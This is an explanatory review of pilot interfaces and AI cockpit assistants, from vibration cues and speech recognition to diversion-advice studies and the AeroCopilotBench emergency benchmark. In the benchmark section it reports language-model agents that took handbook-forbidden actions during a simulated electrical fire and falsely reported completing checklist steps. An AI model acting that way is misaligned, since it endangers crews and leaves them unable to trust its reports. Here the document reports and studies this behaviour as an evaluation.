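Software might eventually predict when a pilot is about to miss an alarm. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*, ten volunteers missed 36% of the alarms in a real flight. Software used their brain activity in the three seconds before each alarm to predict whether they would miss it, and was right up to 67% of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding whether to sound a warning, but it could be good enough for deciding when to add a second cue.

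Sound cues don't help if pilots deliberately ignore them. In *Applications of Multiple Spatial Audio Cues to Rotorcraft Scenarios*, Beers, Bowers and colleagues had military-qualified helicopter pilots fly simulated formation missions while several sounds guided them. In one version, each sound seemed to come from a particular direction. The pilots still concentrated on what they could see, and the collision cues produced no visible evasive action. Pilots said they had consciously suppressed the sounds. They had received no training with the cues and didn't trust them much, so Beers and colleagues recommend training and a lighter visual workload. These preliminary results suggest that presenting information through sound does not automatically free pilots' visual attention.

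### Touch

Cockpits already use touch for some of the most urgent messages, such as the stick shaker's stall warning. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether vibration could also alert pilots to changes in the automation, which they often miss on the mode display.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a simulator experiment with 21 flight instructors. A third saw each change on a display, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third got both. The display-only group noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of event, pilots who felt the vibration responded in about two seconds, compared with five for the display-only group. For most other types, they were about one second faster.

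A gain of about 17 percentage points is large for such a simple device, although each group had only about seven people. Adding the display to the vibration made little difference to detection, so most of the gain came from the wrist vibration. But a vibration can't carry much detail, so the pilot would still need a display to find out which mode is active and what it will do.

The pilots sometimes missed vibrations when they were using the arm with the device on it, for instance to work the controls. This is a serious weakness for a pilot flying by hand, and the signal could also be hidden when the aircraft shakes. Sarter also tested cues at the edge of the visual field, which were less effective than vibration but much more effective than existing mode displays.

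Forces on the control stick can convey more information than vibration alone, because the pilot feels them in the hand that has to respond. *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* describes a stick that stiffens and vibrates as the aircraft nears its limits, such as a stall. Pilots liked the design and performed better with it in both test scenarios, and their workload ratings didn't change. A later experiment, *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, had professional pilots fly a simulated A320 through windshear and icing, and seems not to have found an objective benefit. Force feedback needs more consistent results before designers can rely on it.

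### Speech, from the controller's call to the radio

Speech lets a pilot give or receive an instruction without looking down or letting go of the controls. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* describes an example from EASA in which an assistant listens to the controller, recognises an instruction to change frequency and suggests the new frequency to the crew.

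Suppose the controller says, "Northwind four two six, contact Tower one one eight decimal five two five." The assistant has to complete four steps, each with its own typical error.

| Step | Typical error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: turning sound into words | 118.925 instead of 118.525 | Show the recognised text; query any frequency that no nearby controller uses |
| Interpretation: turning words into an instruction | The call was for Northwind 462 | Check the call sign; show the exact change, such as "Radio 1: 118.525" |
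| Confirmation: getting the pilot's agreement | The pilot approves by reflex | The pilot reads back what they heard, then compares it with the screen |
| Action: carrying out the change | The wrong radio, or an instruction that the controller has since changed | Load the frequency as the standby; cancel the suggestion if a newer call replaces it |

Developers usually measure recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A low rate can still mean many faulty instructions. The call above has 13 words. If a system got 2% of words wrong and the errors were independent, about 23% of such calls would contain at least one:

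1 − 0.98¹³ = 0.23

Real errors tend to cluster in noisy or unclear calls, so the share would probably be lower. The word error rate also treats all words alike, so a wrong digit in the frequency counts the same as a missing "contact", which the crew could easily work out. A more useful test is how often the call sign, instruction and number are all correct, measured separately for different accents, radios and noise levels.

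Aviation's existing safeguard is readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. It works best if the pilot repeats what they heard instead of reading the frequency off the screen. The pilot's and the assistant's versions of the call are then independent, so a difference between them reveals an error.

EASA expects the assistant to help confirm a frequency when the audio is poor. But poor audio also makes speech harder for software to recognize, and it leaves the pilot least able to check the assistant's suggestion. If the pilot and the assistant disagree, the pilot is unsure, or the assistant's confidence is low, the crew should ask the controller to repeat the call. For some instructions, controllers can instead send text over a data link, which avoids speech recognition.

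An assistant that listens to the radio can be useful without speaking. Proxima, a more advanced example in EASA's paper, is a virtual copilot that would monitor the pilot's radio and data link messages and check the aircraft's flight path. If a crew read back 3,000 feet but then set 2,000, such a system could point out the difference.

### Merlin's "Authorize"

Merlin's system does more than the frequency assistant, as it replies to the controller itself and turns the aircraft once the pilot has said "Authorize". If it replies before the pilot has agreed, as the order of events in CNN's account of the demonstration flight suggests, the controller will expect a turn that the pilot may refuse, and might already be using the space that the turn would free. It would be safer for the pilot to authorise the turn before the system reads it back. That would take a few seconds longer, so on a busy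 frequency the system might first answer "stand by".

The spoken reply and the autopilot command should come from the same stored value. If the system misheard "two seven zero" as "two four zero", it would read back 240 and the controller could correct it. With separate processing for speech and flight control, the system could read back 270 but turn to 240.

A fixed word such as "authorize" has advantages for critical commands because the software only has to tell it apart from a few others and can ignore anything else. But if one word approves everything, the pilot can approve too much. If the controller has given both a turn and a descent, "authorize heading" and "authorize descent" would let the pilot accept one and question the other.

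The cockpit should also have a button for the same purpose, because stress changes a person's voice and an oxygen mask changes it more. The two pilots of the King Air that landed with Autoland, for example, were wearing masks.

### Asking questions in plain language

A language model lets a pilot ask a question that nobody programmed, such as "Which alternate has the longest runway with less than 15 knots of crosswind?" Finding the answer by hand could mean opening several pages, and pilots in NASA's landing-planner experiments wanted fewer menus. The quality of the model's advice is a separate problem from how it communicates.

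If the assistant doesn't respond within five seconds, the pilot can't tell whether it is still working, misheard the question or didn't hear it at all. A small light that changes from "listening" to "working" would show that the assistant is working without adding a sound.

Long answers are worse in speech than on a screen, where pilots can skip to the number they need. At 150 words a minute, a 60-word answer takes 24 seconds. An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers nearly a nautical mile in that time. Speech also competes with the radio, so the spoken answer should stop as soon as a controller calls the pilot's aircraft. The text should stay on the screen so that the pilot does not have to ask again.

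Fluent errors are harder to eliminate through design, because a wrong answer can sound as good as a right one. The closest evidence comes from people who were not pilots. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. An AI had classified the alerts, six of them incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's classifications. The other two groups could also examine the same explanations, one on a dashboard and the other by chatting with a language model.

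| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Keeping a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Accepting every AI verdict would have scored 0.70, so the people using chat did hardly better than the AI alone. They also gave up correct answers most often, yet rated chat slightly more useful than the dashboard. The statistical tests show that participants resisted the AI's mistakes less after either kind of explanation. They don't establish that chat was worse than the dashboard, because they compared all three groups together. The participants were reviewing past events rather than flying, and pilots with more expertise might defer to the AI less easily.

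A cockpit could combine the dashboard and the chat. An answer about fuel could highlight the fuel figures it used, so the crew can check them at a glance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest features that make people actively verify an answer. These would be more suitable when the crew is deciding whether to divert than during a busy approach to landing.

Others want to train pilots to ask better questions. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) state that structured prompts, which give the AI the goal, limits and context, improved task success by 64% in single-pilot scenarios such as a diversion with little fuel. The figure comes from an earlier paper by two of them. It appears to be the increase in an average score, from 2.8 without structured prompts to 4.6 with them, so it doesn't mean that 64% more tasks succeeded.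 The 2026 paper doesn't give the number of participants or explain how they were scored, so readers can't evaluate the claim.

Even if the effect is real, it is at least as much a reason to change the design as to train pilots. The aircraft already has the fuel, position and weather data, and the software could add them to every question. A pilot with an engine on fire would then only have to ask, "Where can we land?"

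### One busy approach

Suppose an airliner is eight miles from the runway at night, in heavy rain. The pilot flying is flying by hand and the pilot monitoring is on the radio. The assistant can use a screen, a tone, a voice and a vibrating pad in each seat. A designer might allocate the channels like this:

| Event | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gives a new frequency | Nothing | Text next to the radio: "118.525 in standby" | A voice would compete with the readback |
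| Autothrottle stops controlling speed | Seat vibration and "SPEED NOT CONTROLLED" | The same | The message must reach both pilots even while they are looking outside or listening |
| Rain increases the landing distance, but the runway is long enough | Nothing | Text, with no sound | The crew don't need to act |
| The runway is no longer long enough | Tone and amber text | The same | Both must know at once and decide soon |
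| Pilot monitoring asks about fuel for a second approach | Nothing | One line of text with the fuel figures | The answer can wait for a pause in the radio calls |
| Windshear ahead | The aircraft's own voice warning and red message | The same | The crew must act immediately |

The vibration goes in the seat because the pilot flying has one hand on the control column and the other on the thrust levers, and pilots in Sklar and Sarter's study missed signals on an arm they were using. It has only one meaning, "check the modes", so pilots don't have to decode a pattern. Turbulence might mask it, and simulator tests with realistic motion would be needed to find out whether the seat works better than the wrist.

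The plan also depends on having two pilots. If one becomes incapacitated, the other has to fly, listen to the radio and read the text that would have gone to a colleague. The assistant should hold back the landing-distance update until it affects the decision to land. The pilot might also ask the assistant to handle the frequency change.

If the windshear warning sounds while the assistant is speaking, the assistant must stop mid-word, and it should not start again until a pilot asks.

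## AI advice during diversions and emergencies

A crew diverts when the aircraft can't continue to its planned destination, for example because an engine has failed, a passenger is seriously ill or the airport has closed. The pilots then have to compare other airports using runway data, weather reports, fuel figures and notices, which they usually collect from several separate tools. A digital assistant could just collect this information for them, or it could also recommend an airport. A recommendation could save the most time, but it can also lead a crew to accept an airport they would have rejected after comparing the options themselves.

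### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, Skitka measured both in an experiment where 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

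| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain why they followed the wrong instructions. The aid raised the overall score but made some mistakes much more common, so measuring only the overall score would have missed the problem.

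Airline pilots make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false EICAS message. The article also describes an experiment with electronic checklists that sensed the state of the aircraft. With these checklists, 75% of crews wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper checklists.

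When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" supporting evidence that had never appeared. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find out whether a crew checked an alert. Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

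### Three versions of a flight-planning tool

A false engine message is clearly wrong once a pilot looks at the engine instruments. Route advice is harder to judge because several routes may be acceptable. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots one of three planning tools, with ten pilots per tool:

- With the drawing tool, pilots built a route one leg at a time, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time.
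- The search tool could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain.
- The automatic tool had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In one case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went around the northern end. Nine of the ten pilots with the search tool and nine of the ten with the automatic tool chose the computer's route, which turned close to the storms. Only two of the ten with the drawing tool chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storms.

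Layton and colleagues thought this happened partly because the tool influenced what the pilots thought about, and not only because they trusted it too much. Pilots who drew their own route had to zoom in on the point where it turned beside the storms to draw the next leg. They saw how close the storms were and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots with a computer-generated route mostly looked at the whole route on a national map, where it appeared clear.

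Both routes were reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the computer's suggestion had not made a mistake. In another case, the computer's help clearly improved the result. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north of a storm, but four of the ten with the drawing tool went south into headwinds. The southern route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots with the drawing tool had not looked at the wind map.

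The researchers also built a case in which the computer suggested a poor route. It treated the forecast as certain, so it chose a path between two severe storms over Texas that could have merged. Pilots had to look closely at such a gap when they used the drawing tool, but not when they were shown a finished route on a national map.

### What pilots wanted from an assistant

In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots with fighter backgrounds and one former airline pilot. They averaged 9,230 flying hours. All four could imagine AI being useful, for instance in diagnosing faults or suggesting options in a complex situation.

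The pilots' main worry was that an assistant would become a burden in situations more complex than its designers had expected. If the mission changed, for example, they might have to dismiss alerts that no longer applied or enter new information by hand. Such automation helps when the crew have little to do but adds work when they are busy. The pilots also wanted the final say. One recalled engineers proposing to prevent an aircraft from entering a forbidden area, even though its mission might be inside that area.

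Explanations and trust came up less often. The pilots wanted to know the reason for a suggestion mainly when it differed from what they expected. They also said they had no difficulty monitoring existing automation, which is hard to believe given the research on automation bias. Four interviews can't show how common these views are, but they helped identify problems that designers might overlook.

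### Recommendations compared with continuous support

Pilots usually keep a possible diversion airport in mind throughout a flight. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether an assistant that supports this habit works better than one that appears only in an emergency to recommend an airport. They recruited 32 professional pilots, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, from four German airlines. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with one of four versions of the assistant on a tablet.

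| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | A table of nearby airports with runway, weather, fuel and flying time |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, sorted by the system's score, with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red | The same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
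| Combination | The table with highlights | Recommendations |

A highlight might mark a wet runway, or a crosswind that would be acceptable normally but could be dangerous after an engine failure. The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand:

score = Σ_i w_i × s_i

Here s_i measures how well an airport meets criterion i, such as fuel remaining or runway length, and w_i is the weight of that criterion. Failing a criterion lowered the score more than exceeding it raised the score. Pilots could not easily see why an airport ranked first because there were so many criteria, even though the method is not machine learning. They could, however, edit the criteria.

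Every pilot thought aloud while working through the same three emergencies: an engine failure after leaving Geneva for London, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing.

After the engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided faster on average than those with the baseline, by 85 seconds with recommendations alone, 99 with continuous support and 119 with the combination. The 85-second difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = .066). Almost all the pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the researchers had intended.

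The system recommended diverting to Casablanca for the heart attack. The researchers had expected resistance, because a separate group of four pilots had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with no AI support, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. The case therefore couldn't show how pilots handle a recommendation they disagree with.

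Pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the evidence is weak: p was .073, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The pilots' accounts fit this result and suggest how the combination might help. Six of the eight pilots with the combination used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had already made, compared with two of the eight with recommendations alone. The others in the recommendations group tended to start from the system's answer and then had to check it.

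### A recommendation that ignored the traffic

The Hamburg closure scenario tested whether pilots relied too much on the system. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but its formula did not include traffic. When Hamburg closes, many other aircraft also head for Hanover, which filled up in the real event behind this scenario. If a pilot mentioned the traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of space, so a pilot who chose Hanover had not considered the traffic.

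| Hamburg closure | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the baseline (p = .02). The increases for continuous support (p = .14) and the combination (p = .28) were not significant, but groups of eight are too small to show that these versions are safe or that the combination is better than recommendations alone. Applying the same test to those last two groups gives a p of about .16.

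In the second row of the table, as many pilots thought of the traffic as in the baseline group, which is more encouraging for the combination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recommendations work best when pilots have already formed their own view. They note that earlier research on flight-planning tools also found that recommendations increase over-reliance.

Continuous support helped less when the emergency didn't match the pilots' preparation. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough that they had to reassess nearby airports. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but after it they had time to find a convenient airport near their destination.

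Highlights can also bias a decision. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots with the baseline dismissed the wet runways as harmless or didn't mention them, but many pilots with AI support found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. This may be one reason half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover. Designers should avoid using red for a condition that doesn't rule out an airport.

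Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was seeing all the information in one place, which even the baseline offered. Seventeen pilots found recommendations useful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Only three asked why the system recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know exactly what the figures included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Clear labels would provide this information without an explanation of the algorithm.

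One captain compared the problem to working with a first officer. If the captain names a favourite airport first, the first officer may agree instead of offering a second opinion, so this captain lets the first officer speak first. An assistant could similarly wait for the crew to choose before it shows a recommendation. In other fields, this delay reduces over-reliance, but people dislike it and get no help while making their first choice. Continuous support offers some help during that time, but it can't guarantee that the pilots form their own view.

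### How a language-model assistant works

The diversion system could handle only three types of emergency and used a fixed list of criteria. A language model can respond to combinations of faults that nobody programmed it to handle. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University prototype that connects the language model GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo.

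LeRAAT normally stays in the background and monitors the aircraft's warnings and cautions. It produces advice when one appears or when the pilot asks for help, and the pilot can then type further questions. The steps are as follows:

1. Software in the simulator collects the flight data, the autopilot and autothrottle modes, and all the ECAM messages.
2. A server adds the weather and available runways at nearby airports.
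3. The server searches the aircraft's manuals and other aviation documents for passages related to the problem.
4. It combines the flight data, airport information and ten most relevant passages into one prompt, which asks for a concise answer.
5. The language model writes the advice, which appears in a window in the simulated cockpit. The server keeps the conversation so that the pilot can ask about it.

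Searching the documents before writing an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers first split the manuals into short, overlapping passages, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the current problem, and the server looks for the passages with the closest lists. A common measure of closeness treats two lists as vectors a and b and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

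similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A result near 1 means that the two texts are about similar things, but the passage may still be the wrong one. A procedure for losing one hydraulic system might score almost as high as the procedure for losing two, although the crew would need to do different things. A long procedure could also span several passages, and if the search misses the last one, the model might leave out the final steps.

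Retrieval gives the model aircraft-specific information it may not have learned in training and reduces the risk of invented answers. But the model still rewrites what it retrieves, so it can drop a condition or change a number. The interface should therefore let the crew open the original passage directly from the advice.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two simulated emergencies. In one, the fuel in the left and right tanks became unequal during a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion, the kind of help the crew of Air Transat 236 lacked. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT advised the pilot to continue and land because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

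The pilots valued the diversion advice most. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, and wanted it to have more information about runway directions and notices. Without the notices, an assistant could recommend a closed runway. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the problem faster. But the study had three pilots and did not test wrong advice, so it shows only that the prototype can be useful when its advice is right.

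### Trials in aircraft

The Stanford team has since tested its assistant in flight. Hickman reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 at Edwards Air Force Base. Each pilot flew one scenario with the assistant on an iPad and one without it. The researchers measured workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed faults that were hard to interpret.

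This is a much stronger test than LeRAAT's three-pilot trial. Each pilot serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between pilots matter less. But if every pilot had the assistant in the same scenario, and that scenario was easier, the assistant could look better than it was. In January 2026, the team was still analysing the results but had already built a version of the assistant that can speak and process images.

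Another assistant, Beacon AI's Murdock, made five flights on three operational Air Force KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026, totaling 20 hours, according to Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026). Murdock reads data from the aircraft's systems and gives the crew information, but it can't control the aircraft. The company announced no measurements of how well it helped, so the flights show that the equipment can operate on a military aircraft, but not that crews made better decisions.

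Twenty-one pilots tested AIR-DA, an assistant from the European JARVIS project, in a simulator in 2025. It helped them with tasks such as preparing for arrival and landing. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and studied their workload, situation awareness and trust. They wanted to learn how far the assistant could support a pilot flying alone, but the article reports no results.

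DLR tested DARWIN's teaming display in a simulator, and DARWIN's "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" made four crewed flights in 2025, which included simulated emergencies. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* calls the trials successful, but completing the flights does not show that the system reduces workload, as it is supposed to. DLR is also designing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which would help airline crews assess their options in an emergency.

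### AeroCopilotBench

Developers can find many errors before they involve a pilot. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University built a simulated cockpit in which a language model has to carry out emergency procedures. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, while an imaginary captain flies. It can read instruments and set switches, but it can change hidden conditions, such as whether the engine is on fire, only by taking the necessary actions.

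The benchmark has 73 tasks for two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. The goals and 259 safety rules come from the manufacturers' handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a safety rule, so a run with a dangerous mistake fails even if the model later corrects it.

Twelve models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The table shows five of the models, including the best and the worst.

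| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs with no safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

If GPT-5.6-sol had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task and its runs were independent, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 38% of tasks (0.726³). It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in some tasks. A crew would still have reason to worry about the tasks where the model handled the same emergency correctly in one run and wrongly in another.

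About two thirds of the failed runs reached all the critical goals but left something else undone. Another 32% missed a critical goal. Only 1% completed the procedure but broke a safety rule. A busy crew could easily overlook the most common failure, because the main problem appears to have gone away while a switch is still in the wrong position.

During an electrical fire in the Cessna, one missed step led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to worse mistakes. The model left the standby battery armed, which is the normal setting. The battery kept the fire going, and the fire warning stayed on. The model read the warning five times, and its reasoning text suggested that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the cabin vents and restored electrical power, both of which the handbook forbids while the fire is burning, and ended the run. Nine of the 12 models failed every run of the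 ten electrical-fire tasks.

Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs from four models. In 54% of these runs, the model skipped a step it performed in another run of the same type of emergency, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, without giving a reason. In 39%, it gave a plausible reason for departing from the handbook. For example, all four models opened the vents during an electrical fire to clear the smoke. The categories overlap because one run can contain several mistakes.

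The models had neither the handbooks nor a tool for looking up checklists, so the results underestimate what an assistant with those documents could do. Developers have also released newer models since. But a stronger model may still need a handbook. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on tasks where several models' general knowledge conflicted with the handbook, compared with 80% on a comparison group. Retrieval should help most with errors caused by such conflicts.

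Retrieval is less certain to prevent omissions. When GPT-5.6-sol left out a step, it had usually carried out that step in another run of the same task, so the cause was usually not a lack of knowledge. Tests should therefore repeat each emergency many times with the handbook available. They should also measure the delay before each action in seconds, because this benchmark counts only turns.

### Showing the source and the unfinished steps

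A fluent message such as "electrical fire checklist complete" would hide the failures that AeroCopilotBench found most often. A better display would show each handbook step next to the aircraft's actual state. The table does this for the Cessna fire, just before the model opened the vents.

| Handbook step | State of the aircraft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standby battery off | Armed | **Not done** |
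| Master switch off | Off | Done |
| Cabin vents closed | Closed | Done |
| Cabin heat and air off | Off | Done |
| Fire extinguisher activated | Activated | Done |
| Avionics and other electrical loads off | Off | Done |
| Fire out | Fire warning on | **Not met** |
| Open vents; restore power if needed | Vents closed, power off | Wait until the fire is out |

The missing step is obvious here, and the last row shows why the crew must wait. As with grouped alerts, conventional software should produce the list, so that the list doesn't repeat the model's omissions. Each step's status should come from the switches and sensors, since some models in the benchmark reported completing steps they had not carried out. Where an aircraft has no sensor for a switch, a pilot would have to confirm the step.

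Pilots already work this way with a colleague. One pilot interviewed in 2021 explained that every checklist action should produce some response, which the crew look for before moving on. The display lets the crew make the same check when an assistant does the work. It should also stop the assistant from continuing when an expected response, such as the fire warning going out, has not occurred.

Crews need a way to deliberately skip a step on the list, because a procedure can be wrong for the situation. The crew of Qantas 32 refused to transfer fuel into a leaking wing, and a display that kept marking that step as overdue would have added pressure to do it. A label such as "skipped by crew: fuel leak" would keep the decision visible without prompting the crew to do the step again.

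Pilots have no checklist to compare diversion advice with, but the display can show which factors the calculation leaves out, as suggested for NASA's landing planner. Telling pilots about these omissions in advance may not be enough. In the Hamburg experiment, pilots knew that the system considered only the factors in its table, yet six of the eight who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic. Nobody has tested whether a reminder beside the recommendation would work better.

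### Disagreeing with the assistant

EASA expects advanced assistants to hold discussions with the crew. Under objective HF-05 of its concept paper, which covers complex situations in normal operations, the system should be able to recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one. If the pilot rejects its proposal, it must be able to process the rejection and act on it. Under HF-08, it should also be able to propose alternative solutions and support its position.

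Suppose the assistant recommends Hanover and the captain rejects it because of the traffic. If the system only removes Hanover from the list, it might next recommend Bremen, which could fill up for the same reason. To make a better recommendation, the system needs the captain's reason for rejecting Hanover. The captain could tap "traffic", and the system could then lower the ranking of every airport that is likely to receive other flights diverted from Hamburg.

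The diversion experiment included a simple form of this discussion. Some pilots edited the criteria when they disagreed with them or when their preferred airport was missing from the recommendations. Most of these pilots changed the criteria until the system agreed with their choice, then took the agreement as confirmation, although such confirmation is weak. One pilot could not get the system to agree and reconsidered the decision, which is a more useful result of a disagreement.

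Pilots must not be required to give a reason for their decision, because a pilot with a failed engine may not have time. NASA's landing-planner experiment also suggested that when an assistant is wrong, being persuasive makes it more dangerous. The assistant should therefore make its case once, in a line or two, and then help with the airport the crew have chosen. It should reopen the question only if something important changes, such as stronger headwinds that would leave the aircraft with less than its reserve fuel on arrival.

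## Startle, stress and displays that adapt to the pilot

A pilot who has just heard an engine explode may be unable to compare diversion airports, even if a display presents them clearly. Shock and stress temporarily reduce how much a person can notice, remember and work out. Designers can allow for this by keeping the interface simple in every emergency. A more ambitious approach is to measure the pilot's condition and change the interface to suit it.

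### Startle, surprise and stress

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang or a lurch of the aircraft. The pilot blinks, flinches and tenses up, and their heart beats faster. The first facial movement comes about 14 milliseconds after the event, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). Startle can disrupt simple movements for about 3 seconds, complex movements for up to 10 seconds, and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds.

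Surprise is a mismatch between what a pilot expects and what happens. It can be caused by the absence of an event, such as a descent that fails to begin. A display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling them.

Acute stress is a longer state of arousal that can follow startle or surprise. In a model by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots interpret events through a frame, their current explanation of the situation. When an event surprises them, they have to find a new frame, which takes deliberate thought. Stress makes the search harder, and an unsuccessful search adds to the stress.

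Startle pulls attention towards its cause, which may not be the most important thing in the cockpit. Surprised pilots search for an explanation, and the search fills their working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Under stress, pilots tend to scan fewer instruments and accept the explanation that comes to mind most easily.

### Experiments with startled and surprised pilots

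Diarra and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which 22 pilots faced a simulated engine failure. About 45% crashed or tried to land on water when the failure was unexpected, while none crashed when they expected it. In another experiment, 18 pilots heard a fire bell and a loud bang during an approach in bad weather. About a third then did worse at abandoning the approach, and some continued the approach when it was unsafe.

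Surprise also affects well-practised procedures. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. All had practised with predictable stalls beforehand, but they had significantly more difficulty following the standard recovery steps when the stall surprised them.

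In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator. During each scenario, the pilots heard a series of digits and pressed a button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

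Each extra point on the startle scale was associated with a response about 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no separate significant effect, perhaps because the events weren't complex enough to need much explaining. The pilots' task affected response time at least as much as startle did. After accounting for startle and surprise, an engine failure slowed responses by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, while going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add only about 200 milliseconds.

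The effects of a lightning strike and a blank display faded quickly. When pilots had to struggle to control the aircraft, their responses stayed slow for the whole 28-second test. Responses slowed similarly after a false stall warning, even though it required no control inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the continuous alarm was responsible. If so, an alarm like the stick shaker on the Lion Air flight may make it harder for pilots to work out what triggered it.

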